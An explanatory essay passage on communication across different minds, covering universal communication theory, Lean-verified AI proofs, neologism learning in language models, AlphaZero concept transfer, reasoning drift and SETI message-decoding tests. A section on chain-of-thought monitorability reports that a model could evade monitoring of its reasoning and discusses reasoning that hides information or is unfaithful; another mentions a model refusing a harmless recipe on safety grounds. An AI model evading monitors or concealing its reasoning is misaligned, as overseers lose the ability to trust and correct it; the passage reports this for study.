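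The user now picks interpreters at random according to *P*, rather than working through a list, and checks each one as before. Juba and Sudan prove that this takes longer than it takes the users the server was built for by a factor that grows at most roughly with the square of 1/agreement. An agreement of 0.3 gives a factor of about ten. An agreement of one in a thousand could give a factor of around a million, and a random 100-bit password still makes the search infeasible. A user unsure which of two theories about the server is right can give each half of the probability. This at most halves the agreement that the right theory would have had alone, so the search takes at most about four times as long.

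Freudenthal assumed a humanlike receiver. In this theory, likeness is a matter of degree, and communication gets harder as likeness decreases. A language model trained on human text presumably has high agreement with its users. A chess engine isn't built for conversation, so it is hard to say what its *Q* would be.

Even when a check reports only success or failure, the user can sometimes learn more than that one interpreter is wrong. Suppose the server accepts only yes for numbers above some cut-off and only no for the rest, and there are 1,024 possible cut-offs. Trying them in order could mean over a thousand mistakes. A user who always goes with the majority of the remaining cut-offs makes at most ten, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. In *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning*, Juba and Vempala prove that for goals settled in a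 single exchange, finding a way to communicate is the same problem as learning from mistakes this way. They also find that the user needs richer feedback than success or failure for more complicated strategies.

### Proofs that a computer checks

The closest match to Bob's situation today is probably in mathematics, where AI systems produce proofs that people can't follow and a computer checks them. Such proofs can be written in Lean, a programming language in which every statement has an exact meaning, and a program confirms that each step follows from the rules. The check works regardless of who wrote the proof and doesn't require understanding the idea behind it. In the terms of Goldreich and colleagues, the program provides safe sensing.

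These proofs show how much people can accomplish with a reliable check, even when they don't understand what they are checking. They don't show that trial and error can make up for the lack of a shared language, because the AI system and the mathematicians, unlike Alice and Bob, can already both write Lean.

In October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of results from an unreleased model, many with Lean versions (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a Lean certificate. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, no fast algorithm can give even a slightly better approximation than the standard methods, unless fast algorithms also exist for a huge range of other hard problems. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet.

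Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for many years towards proving the conjecture. She found the paper impossible to read without help from AI. The paper centres on a code, a way of representing information, that resembles neither of the two she would have expected, and she called it "some alien craziness". She still suspects that a proof using a more natural code exists, but she also thought there was "a lot for us to learn from the aliens".

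Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra model what one component was supposed to guarantee, and Astra acted as interpreter, assembling an answer from claims scattered across the paper. The certificate covers the formal proof but not Astra's explanation of it, so a reader who relies on the explanation must either trust it or check it by hand.

The check matters in practice even among OpenAI's own results. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, repeats OpenAI's warning that some results without Lean versions "could have issues". OpenAI also plans to fund workshops on understanding the major results, which mathematicians would not need if they wanted only certainty.

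Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Someone who asks for a counterexample but forgets the word "positive" could get 0³ + 1³ = 1³, with a valid proof. This is the same mistake as accepting 1 and 91 as the factors of 91.

One less obvious trap is that subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 0 − 1 is 0. The statement that *n* − 1 is always less than *n* therefore fails when *n* is 0. Such mistakes are easier to find than a gap in a long proof, since a statement is usually much shorter than its proof. But the reader must also check the definitions that the statement uses, and the definitions that those use in turn.

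Outside mathematics, a formal proof is always about a description of something. Given a formal description of the lock, Lean could confirm that a program never opens the vault without a valid code, but someone still has to check whether the real lock matches the description. And nobody has a formal statement to prove for many things an overseer would like to know, such as whether the owner would approve of what the system is doing.

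## The fourth view: AI systems already use our words, and the missing ones must be added

An overseer who can't turn "the owner would approve" into a formal statement can still ask a language model about it in English, without a primer. But if Hewitt and colleagues are right, "approve" may stand for something slightly different in the model, and some of the model's concepts may have no word.

Been Kim, one of the three, drew their picture of two overlapping sets in 2022. *H* contains what humans know and *M* what machines know. AlphaZero never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts could be read from its network, so these concepts belong in the overlap. AlphaGo's 37th move seems to come from the part of *M* outside *H*.

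Hewitt and colleagues propose coining words, or neologisms, for concepts that people and AI systems don't share. A full list of activations is too detailed for anyone to think with, while "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is too vague to predict a move. Chess terms such as "fork" and "pin" have a useful level of detail between the two. A new word also discourages people from assuming they already know the concept, so "sentiment-M" would have been a safer label for the sentiment neuron.

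People can also combine a new word with old ones. Given a word for the model's own idea of a good answer, a user could ask for an answer that is good in that sense but short, and see whether the result is useful. Hewitt and colleagues count a word as successful if people can use it to do something useful, which is close to the test that Juba and Sudan apply to Bob.

### Teaching a model one new word

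A language model begins by replacing each word of its input with a vector. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, use this to add a word:

1. They add an entry to the model's vocabulary and give it the vector of some unrelated word, such as "accurate".
2. They freeze the rest of the model.
3. They take a set of questions and add "Give me a ___ answer" to each, with the new word in the gap. They pair each question with an answer that shows the intended meaning and one that does not.
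4. They adjust the new vector little by little, so that the model becomes more likely to give the first kind of answer and less likely to give the second.
5. They ask the model what the word means.

This is ostension, since nobody gives the model a definition. The model also behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

They tried this on Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, with 2,100 training examples for each word and 100 fresh questions for testing. They measured success by how far the word moved the model from its usual behaviour towards that of the examples:

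```
gap closed = (score with the word − usual score)
             / (score of the examples − usual score)
```

Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the examples for one of the words averaged 1.2. A word that brought Gemma's average down to 22 would have closed half the gap.

| Trained meaning | Usual | Examples | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
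| Long answer | 778 words | 1,512 words | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 787 words | 90 words | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 42.9 sentences | 1.2 sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 0.3% of words | 9% of words | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 1.6 out of 10 | 8.5 out of 10 | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 1.3 out of 10 | 9.1 out of 10 | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 1.3 out of 10 | 7.6 out of 10 | 103% | 127% | 24% |

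The last three columns show how much of the gap each method closed. Except for long answers, the new words worked almost perfectly.

### Asking the model what the word means

When the experimenters asked Gemma for synonyms of its single-sentence word, the list included "absence", "no" and, more oddly, "lack". They then replaced the new word with "lack" and asked an unmodified Gemma to "Give me a lack answer". The average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing about 65% of the gap to a single sentence. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model that had never been trained on the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because models treat them as equivalent and people apparently don't.

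"Machine-only" may be too strong, since a person asked for a "lack answer" might also keep it brief. The wording of the request alone doesn't explain the effect, because "Give me a record answer" closed none of the gap. Some of the other synonyms look like leftovers from training. The word for frequent use of "like" started from the vector for "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Gemma had learned to use the word but could not give a working synonym for it, as none of these made it use "like" much more often.

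Longer descriptions did better. The experimenters asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had Gemini condense the replies into an instruction, which they then gave Gemma in place of the word. On average, the instruction closed 83% of the gap, compared with 92% for the word itself. Gemma described its word for wrong answers as "like a digital shrug", although no training example had described the word. An overseer can't rely on such a description without testing it, but the test is simple and doesn't require understanding the model's internal workings.

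*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) repeated the method on another model, Mistral 7B. A new word for short answers cut the average answer from 303 words to 53, but a plain English instruction cut it to 55. For answers suited to young children, the instruction scored 6.9 out of 10 and the new word 6.1. Using both new words at once lowered the child-friendliness score to 4.1, not far above the usual 3.0. When asked what the word for child-friendly answers meant, Mistral sometimes made up words, including "poornessily". Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to produce the new word.

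A new word therefore has little advantage over English for anything people can already describe. It should be more useful for concepts that are hard to put into words, and there is some evidence that it is. Hewitt and colleagues trained one word on answers that were more probable under Gemini than a reference answer, a property that is hard to explain to Gemma. With the word in the prompt, 67% of Gemma's answers had the property, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead.

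People chose both of these concepts. The position paper also describes an experiment in the other direction, from machine to human, in which Gemma scored its own answers and the experimenters trained a word on the contrast between the best and the worst. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely good" in this new sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one, but when asked for one that was "extremely not good", it refused on safety grounds. The user learns from this that Gemma gives refusals low marks. But the two kinds of answer averaged 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, so the word captured Gemma's preferences only loosely.

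### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from a study of AlphaZero and involves no words. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts without deciding in advance what they might be.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For any position, the search finds a best line of play and several worse ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a vector *v*, and that AlphaZero prefers one line to another because the concept is more strongly present in it. If *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the network's activations along the better and the worse line, then at every move *t*:

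```
v · z⁺(t)  >  v · z⁻(t)
```

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Among the vectors that satisfy these conditions, a computer searches for one with few non-zero entries, to keep out irrelevant information. If a plan aims to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

This produces many vectors, most of them useless, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that another player could learn. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. As a control, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

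The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each vector from activation patterns in grandmasters' games, and then from those in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original vectors passed both filters. The grandmasters' comments suggest that many of the concepts that passed were still new combinations of familiar ideas.

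In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, then retreated it to the same square. The advanced pawn left the enemy king weaker, so AlphaZero could later sacrifice its queen and come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost.

Each of the four grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

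| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the results for the 13 concepts imply at least 0.3. Even with the larger error, the gain would still be hard to explain by chance.

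The cause is less clear. No grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions for comparison, as the student program had, so the experiment can't show whether the grandmasters learned a particular concept or learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think that players at this level already look for such moves.

The grandmasters learned entirely from example positions, with no definitions and no indication of which puzzles shared a concept. Schut and colleagues say they used this method to bypass the need for a common language. They also had trouble describing the concepts, and their best attempt at describing one was "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". The experiment therefore supports the claim that people can acquire machine concepts, but it doesn't yet support using new words to do it.

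Teaching by example also has limits. Vera (2026), in *Lexical Consensus*, taught simple programs invented words such as "slithy" and "vorpal" by pairing them with images. The programs learned a word easily when its examples lay close together in the representation they used for images. When a word covered two kinds of thing that lay far apart there, they did little better than chance, whether or not people would consider the two kinds related in meaning. If people learn in a similar way, the hardest machine concepts for them to learn will be those that group things they see as unrelated. Hewitt and colleagues accept a version of this point, saying that a new word works only for a concept just beyond what the learner already understands.

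### Are the existing words enough?

When people learn something, they usually describe it by combining words they already have rather than coining a new one, and a description that nobody can give in existing words is hardly an explanation. On this view, researchers need better ways to translate machine concepts into English, not a larger vocabulary. Natural language autoencoders attempt this kind of translation. The experiments above give this view some support, since Gemma's own descriptions did almost as well as the trained words and Park's plain instructions did at least as well.

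Hewitt and colleagues concede that a long enough description may exist for any concept, but reply that long descriptions are a poor tool for thinking and talking. Someone who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would never form words like "houseboat" or "courthouse". This makes the dispute mostly about convenience, which matters a good deal to an overseer who has to discuss hundreds of unfamiliar concepts. Schut and colleagues give a stronger reason for adding new words. Any description in existing words will make a new concept sound like the old ones, so readers may think they have understood it when they haven't.

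Words also need people to use them. Chess players settled on "fork" and "pin" by playing and discussing games together. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, cite studies in which people and AI models came to use the same expressions for objects during a conversation. They doubt that this proves shared understanding, because a model can match a person's wording just by repeating it.

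### Will larger models come to share human concepts?

Another objection is that the problem will solve itself. A few years ago, language models could barely write a coherent paragraph, and now they write poetry, code and emails that people find natural. The overlap between *M* and *H* has grown with every generation of larger models trained on more data, so perhaps it will keep growing until the difference no longer matters. AlphaZero makes this more plausible, because it developed human-like concepts without any human examples.

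Hewitt and colleagues answer that the gap may narrow while machines catch up with people and widen again once machines overtake them. Nobody yet knows how to do what a superhuman system does, so some of its concepts must be new to people. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a result consistent with this. The early layers of a chess network that plays at grandmaster level encode human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength, the figure drops to between 50% and 65%. This does not prove that the deeper layers use different concepts, because they might still contain the human ones in a form that is harder to read out.

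Both sides could be right, because the overlap can grow while *M* grows faster. Physics and games both offer evidence on the wider question of whether different systems converge on the same concepts at all.

### Does written reasoning stay readable?

The fourth view assumes that models use English words more or less as people do. That is becoming less certain for their written reasoning, and even for what they write to users. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives an example of "Claudish", the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", meaning that only owners can merge. People have built translators for Claudish. Reasoning that users don't normally see can be much harder to understand. A passage from OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, includes the line "Ear illusions."

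Sullivan and Koller blame a common method of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and it receives a reward only if the answer is correct. Nothing rewards it for using words in the ordinary way while it reasons. They measure drift as:

```
drift = average over prompts of D(human text ‖ model text)
```

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the model gives low probability to text people would write. They prove that this kind of training sets no upper limit on drift, whereas training a model to imitate a fixed set of texts sets one.

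They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that keeping reasoning readable may reduce performance. The proof doesn't establish this, because their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning. By that measure, a model that reasoned in flawless English and never made a mistake would have drifted infinitely far from people, because people sometimes make mistakes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, provides better evidence that readability may reduce performance. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and when its developers penalised the mixing, readability improved but performance fell.

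Sullivan and Koller tested three small models on school mathematics problems. They cut off each model's reasoning at various points and had other models guess the final answer from what was left, without seeing the question. For two of the models, Llama and Gemma, reward training made the reasoning harder to follow than imitation did. The third, Qwen, could already solve many of the problems, and its reasoning stayed about as readable. This suggests that drift happens when a model has to discover something new. For both Llama and Gemma, copies given separate reward training were also worse at following each other's reasoning than copies trained by imitation. If that holds for large models, a vocabulary worked out with one model might not carry over to the next.

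Leading developers give mixed reports of how readable their models' reasoning is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. Google DeepMind describes the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation", but harder to monitor than that of earlier models. OpenAI reports "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning, and says that Astra can do far more tasks without writing out any reasoning. The companies define and measure readability differently, so readers cannot tell from these reports whose models are the most readable.

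Davies and Bearman distinguish text that is readable from text that is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A model might settle on an answer and then write a plausible argument for it, or hide information in its choice of words. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text, but it did find that Astra could evade monitoring of its reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed it to try.

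Readability also depends on the reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tests it by having a weaker model continue a stronger one's unfinished reasoning, which is closer to the position of an overseer less capable than the system. Even a reader who follows every sentence may not know which ones mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares how much each step of a model's reasoning affected the outcome with how important the step looks from its text. The text was a reasonable guide to a step's importance when the model's answer was wrong, but almost no guide when the answer was right.

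## Do readers decode self-describing messages?

People can test a self-describing message by giving it to someone who has never seen it. Frank Drake did this soon after a 1961 meeting at Green Bank, West Virginia, about the search for signals from other civilizations. He sent a string of 1s and 0s to the nine other participants. According to Heller (2017), in *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media*, only the engineer Bernard Oliver answered, with a string of his own that formed a picture of an olive in a Martini glass. Oliver had clearly seen that Drake's string was a picture, but Heller thinks that even an educated person could hardly have interpreted it. About a year later, an electronics engineer who had found the string in a magazine for amateur code breakers sent Drake a correct solution.

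### How 1,679 bits make a picture

In Freethink's *How to talk to aliens*, the journalist Daniel Oberhaus says Drake's test string became the blueprint for the Arecibo message. On 16 November 1974, during a ceremony for the upgraded Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico, astronomers beamed 1,679 bits at a star cluster about 22,000 light years away. The broadcast took less than three minutes. *Colloquium* (2026), a review of radio astronomy at Arecibo, calls it more of a demonstration than an attempt at contact.

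The receiver has to cut the string into rows of the right length, and the only clue is the number of bits. Since 1,679 is 23 × 73 and both of these are prime, the bits fill a rectangle in only two ways, as 73 rows of 23 or as 23 rows of 73. The same trick works with 15 bits:

```
101101111101101

5 rows of 3        3 rows of 5

■ · ■              ■ · ■ ■ ·
■ · ■              ■ ■ ■ ■ ■
■ ■ ■              · ■ ■ · ■
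■ · ■
■ · ■
```

Someone who knows the Latin alphabet sees an H in the left-hand arrangement, and anyone else can at least see that it is the tidier one. Arranging the Arecibo message in 73 rows of 23 bits produces pictures of a person, the DNA double helix, the solar system and the telescope, along with some numbers.

A single missed or extra bit can ruin the clue. A receiver who missed one bit would count 1,678, which is 2 × 839, and get a strip two dots wide. One who picked up an extra bit would count 1,680, which can be arranged as a rectangle in 38 ways, not counting a single row or column. The receiver also can't tell from the count whether the rows run from left to right, and could easily end up with the mirror image.

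In 1988 the artist Joe Davis displayed the message in the science library of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He used 1,679 glass bottles and put water in those that stood for 1. Davis told Centauri Dreams that, as far as he knew, nobody decoded it, and that people argued about whether it was art. This is weak evidence, because visitors had little reason to suspect a message. Davis had set the bottles 23 across, so visitors didn't have to work out the layout, but he spread the racks over 18 aisles, which would have made it hard to see the whole picture at once.

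### Twelve hours with a message that has no pictures

*Testing SETI Message Designs* (Busch and Reddick, 2009) describes a much more careful test. Michael Busch wrote a message that moves from arithmetic to physics, somewhat as Lincos does, and Rachel Reddick tried to decode it. The message uses four symbols, 0 to 3, grouped into eight-symbol words. It is 113,960 symbols long, but each part appears about three times on average, so the content without repeats is roughly 75 kilobits, or nine kilobytes. Reddick's copy lacked the first 10–20% of the message and about 2% of the rest, to imitate a real detection. She worked mostly with pencil and paper.

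Reddick first noticed that two words, 00000000 and 00010000, were far more common than any others and occurred almost equally often. The second often came immediately before the first, but never the other way round. Brackets behave like this, because ")(" appears wherever one statement follows another, while "()" would enclose nothing. She then looked at short statements inside the brackets:

```
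( 10000003  01000001  10000003 )      3 = 3
( 10022133  01000001  10022133 )    671 = 671
( 10000001  01000100  20000001 )      1 ≠ −1
( 10000001  01000100  10000000 )      1 ≠ 0
```

From these she worked out the signs for "equals" and "does not equal". She also worked out how Busch wrote numbers. The first digit is 1 for positive numbers and 2 for negative ones, and the other seven give the number in base four. For example, 0022133 is 2 × 256 + 2 × 64 + 1 × 16 + 3 × 4 + 3, or 671. Busch included separate signs for "at least" and "at most", so a reader who took = to mean "at most" would have to explain why Busch used two signs for the same thing.

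Variables came next, followed by addition, multiplication, subtraction, division and powers. Division led to a sign for the decimal point, which Busch needed for his first two named quantities, *e* and π. The published listing gives *e* as 2.78183 instead of 2.71828. Another line correctly gives *e*² as 7.38906, so a reader who squared 2.78183 would notice the mistake. In arithmetic, a reader can often catch the sender's errors this way.

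Busch then moved on to physics with lines like these, here in ordinary notation:

```
α   = 1 / 137.035999
μ   = 1836.15267
m_p = μ × m_e
```

The first number is the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of the electric force, and the second is the proton's mass divided by the electron's. Both are dimensionless. Further lines connect them to the Planck units, units of mass, length and time built from constants such as the speed of light.

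Reddick found this step from mathematics to physics the hardest part of the whole message, probably because until then she could check a line by doing the sum. Calculation can't confirm that α is 1/137.035999, and the line means nothing to a reader who doesn't recognise the number and guess that the subject has changed. Recognising it also depends on habit. A physicist from a tradition that always used the square root of α, about 0.0854, might not recognise 1/137.035999 despite knowing the same physics.

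After that, the decoding became easy again. Busch defined the proton, neutron and electron by their masses and charges, and then defined atoms by how many of each they contain. He gave more detail for hydrogen, including the wavelengths of some of the light it emits. The first is 1.30587 × 10³⁴ Planck lengths, which is the 21-centimetre wave from the Voyager cover. Busch meant the atoms to explain the molecules that followed. Reddick worked partly in the other direction, recognising the formulas for hydrogen gas, water and oxygen and using them to speed up the rest of the decoding.

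The last two parts describe the Sun and its planets. Busch introduced a new word for something with a mass of 1.989 × 10³⁰ kilograms, a temperature of 5,778 kelvin and a particular mixture of elements, and Reddick identified it as the Sun. Eight more entries give distances and times that obey Kepler's third law, under which the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. One of these planets has an atmosphere that is about 21% oxygen. Busch and Reddick count this detail as a minimal description of life on Earth, because oxygen reacts so readily that something must keep replacing it. Reddick finished after about twelve hours.

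It helped that Busch had told Reddick the message was not a picture with a prime number of dots in each row, and that she already knew what the Sun is made of. The published listing suggests that such knowledge made the message easier for her than it would have been for a reader from elsewhere. It gives the Earth's radius as 3.9 × 10⁴⁴ Planck lengths, which would make the Earth nine times as wide as the Sun. The exponent should be 41. Either the error is only in the published listing, or it didn't stop Reddick because she knew which planet was meant.

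The entry for the Earth ends with two words that Busch labelled "Life" and "Humanity" but never defined. A reader can tell only that they belong to the Earth and to none of the other planets.

Busch and Reddick also gave the message to five undergraduates, who each spent no more than an hour on it. Three identified the brackets, and two of those also worked out "equals", "does not equal" and the whole numbers. Busch and Reddick acknowledge that the students might have got much further with more time. Still, Reddick, who worked in a physics department, was the only person in the test to reach the step into physics, and also got past it.

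She also tried one of the Cosmic Call messages, which consist of pictures, and found it trivial because she only had to change the width of her text editor's window until the pictures appeared. The first twelve pictures contain roughly the same information as Busch's message but take up about two and a half times as many bits. Pictures are easier for people to decode, but that may not be true for other kinds of readers.

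### Larger crowds

Heller ran a much bigger test in April 2016, when he posted an invented alien message of 1,902,341 bits on Twitter and Facebook. That number is 7 × 359 × 757, and the bits form seven pages, each 359 dots wide and 757 high. The first page is an empty frame. The next two show the numbers from 0 to 756 and the first 757 prime numbers. The others show a wave, an alien, a radio telescope and the alien's home.

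Above each of these pictures are two numbers, a length and a time in the aliens' own units. On the page with the wave, they give the wavelength of the signal, 66.3 centimetres, and its travel time, 50 years. Readers knew both from the announcement, so they could work out the rest by proportion:

```
height of the alien = 66.3 cm  × (6.048  × 10³⁴) / (1.6368 × 10³⁴) ≈ 245 cm
its lifetime        = 50 years × (4.2038 × 10⁵²) / (1.1677 × 10⁵²) ≈ 180 years
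```

Heller deliberately made the units about 2.5 times as large as the usual Planck units. Some participants noticed the mismatch, but most converted the numbers correctly, since only the proportions matter.

The first solutions arrived the next day, and by the deadline in June Heller had 66 correct ones from 71 people, two of them still at school. About half of the solutions were independent, and the others drew on public discussion or a spoiler posted on 7 May. Few submissions before that date were correct, but most after it were. Nobody knows how many people tried and gave up, so the success rate is unknown.

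Participants also had to answer six questions, such as how tall the aliens are and how long they live. The questions revealed what the numbers above the pictures referred to, which is much of what a real receiver would have to work out. Heller accepts that nobody has yet shown readers would manage without them. Even with the questions, many participants interpreted the 50 years on the page with the wave as the wave's period, which is a sensible reading.

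Participants in *A Sign in Space*, an art project by Daniela de Paulis, had no such questions to guide them. In May 2023 a European probe orbiting Mars transmitted a message she had designed with a small group of scientists. The European Space Agency (ESA) says a community of 5,000 volunteers extracted it from the raw radio data in ten days. They got a picture of white dots on a black background and spent the next year trying to interpret it.

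A father and daughter, Ken and Keli Chaffin, decoded the message in June 2024. DePaulis quotes their explanation in *A Sign in Space Message Decoded*. They treated the dots as the starting position of a cellular automaton, a grid that changes step by step according to a fixed rule. They took the rule from the message's header. It splits the grid into two-by-two blocks and rotates any block that contains exactly one dot. After 6,625 steps the dots formed diagrams of five amino acids, which broke up at the next step. In the diagrams, clusters of one, six, seven and eight dots represented atoms of hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen.

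The designers confirmed that they meant to send amino acids, but KTVZ, an American television station, reported that the volunteers could not agree on what the amino acids represent. De Paulis says in Green Bank Observatory's *When aliens call who will answer the phone* that she wanted to "foster multiple interpretations", so there may be no right answer, and it would be unfair to call the disagreement a failure.

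An online contest in June 2022 went to the other extreme, with a message that had structure but no meaning. The organiser posted a file of 2,095 numbers and gave people two weeks to find the program that had produced it, which they did in two days. The program starts with the list 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5 and repeatedly appends numbers to it. At each step it takes the next two numbers, *x* and *y*. If either has an absolute value greater than 2, it appends *x*/2 and moves on by one place. Otherwise it appends *xy* + 1, *x* − *y* and *y* − *x* and moves on by two. The organiser thought afterwards that the puzzle had been too easy, partly because the file stored its numbers in a format that most computers use. But the solution could be checked, because the winner's program reproduced the file exactly.

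### Finding the layout automatically

*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) points out that a receiver may not know how the sender encoded or compressed the data, or even whether the data are an image, a recording or something else. A computer can work out some of this without knowing what the message is about.

Zenil, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction*, find a picture's width by trying every width. For each one, they cut the picture into four-by-four-dot patches and estimate how simple each patch is, using a catalogue of what very short programs produce. Most widths scramble the picture and make it look random. At the right width the patches become simpler, so a graph of complexity against width dips sharply. For the Arecibo message, the dip is at 23. The method doesn't depend on the sender having chosen prime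 numbers, so a receiver could use primes as confirmation instead, as Douglas Vakoch suggests in Science News' *Here’s how we could begin decoding an alien message using math*.

In a test on 102 photographs and other images, the correct width had the lowest complexity in 80% of cases. The method is more sensitive to noise. With about 1.5% of the Arecibo bits flipped, complexity dipped only slightly at the correct width of 23, and the dip disappeared when more bits were flipped. The method tolerated far more noise when each dot was enlarged to a six-by-six block, but the sender would have to do this before transmitting the picture.

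Mahon (2025), in *Local Compositional Complexity*, objects that a method that rewards simplicity will score a blank signal highest. His own method finds the shortest description of the data and splits it into two parts, one for patterns that recur and combine into larger patterns and one for everything else. Only the length of the pattern part counts towards the score. Random noise scores low because almost none of its description is in that part, and a blank signal scores low because its whole description is short. The Arecibo message scores highest at a width of 23.

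The second-best width was 22. At that width, each row starts one dot too early, so the human figure leans left but is still recognisable. Mahon considers this a reasonable result for a method that was given no examples of human figures. He has no proof that a high score always indicates a message, and he chose the kind of pattern to look for because human language and human vision both use it.

None of this helps the computer identify the figure as a person. Zenil and colleagues write that the pictures in the message seem to depend almost entirely on human visual conventions, without which their meaning would be "essentially impossible to recognise".

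The tests suggest why structure is so much easier to recover than meaning. A reader can check a guess about structure against the message itself. The right width turns a mess into a picture, the right program reproduces the file, and the right rule turns scattered dots into molecules after thousands of steps, which is unlikely to happen by accident. To check a guess about meaning, the reader needs something outside the message. Reddick could use her knowledge of physics because Busch had sent numbers that physicists know. Readers could not work out the meaning when a message offered nothing of the kind, as with "Humanity".

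### Tests with language models

Researchers have begun to give language models such tests, though with small invented languages instead of interstellar messages. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that its tasks were difficult for models that had done very well on standard tests of reasoning and language.

Cordella and Cappelli (2026), in *Intercepting the Kangaroo*, built a miniature version of Quine's problem. Their world has 32 scenes that differ in the shape, colour, motion and number of objects. A language model describes each scene in an invented language that has no words for shape and uses single words for combinations of colour and motion, such as ZUMU for "red and fast". A simple program has to work out the dictionary. The experimenters wrote the dictionary, so they know exactly when the program is wrong.

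In one experiment, the experimenters showed the program only the 24 scenes in which "red and fast" and "red triangle" apply equally well. Learners that only watched chose "red triangle" in all 50 runs. Another learner could also ask for scenes on which its remaining guesses disagreed, such as a red triangle that isn't moving. It never settled on the wrong meaning, though it left the word unresolved in 22 of the 50 runs. When the experimenters removed those scenes from the world, it either reported that both meanings were possible or gave no answer.

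The reader of an interstellar message, like the learners that only watched, depends on the sender having included the right examples, whereas an overseer can ask for more. However, the speaker in these experiments was honest and consistent, and when the experimenters garbled 5% or more of its words, a few wrong meanings were accepted.

Two words were too complicated for the program to decode, including one that means "more objects than in the previous scene". Claude models proposed definitions for these words, and the program tested each one on new scenes before accepting it. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 18% of these cases and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 72%, with no wrong definitions accepted. Anthropic has since released more capable models, which would presumably do better. The set-up mattered as much as the model. On the word for "more objects", Sonnet's success rate went from 30%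 to 0% to 90% as the experimenters changed the prompt and the code that read its replies.

### A reader that never learned from people

A human reader brings more to a message than mathematics and physics. Reddick knew how chemists write water, which constants physicists consider important and what someone describing the solar system would probably mention. Heller says that a truly blind test is impossible on Earth because it would require two civilizations that had developed astronomy independently. When a human reader succeeds, nobody can tell how much the success depended on the laws of physics and how much on an education similar to the sender's. Human failures are a little more informative, because a reader with less in common with the sender would usually find the message harder, though a more capable reader might still decode it.

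Current language models can't replace the human reader here, because they learned from human writing. That writing includes explanations of the Arecibo message, and Busch and Reddick published their message with its solution.

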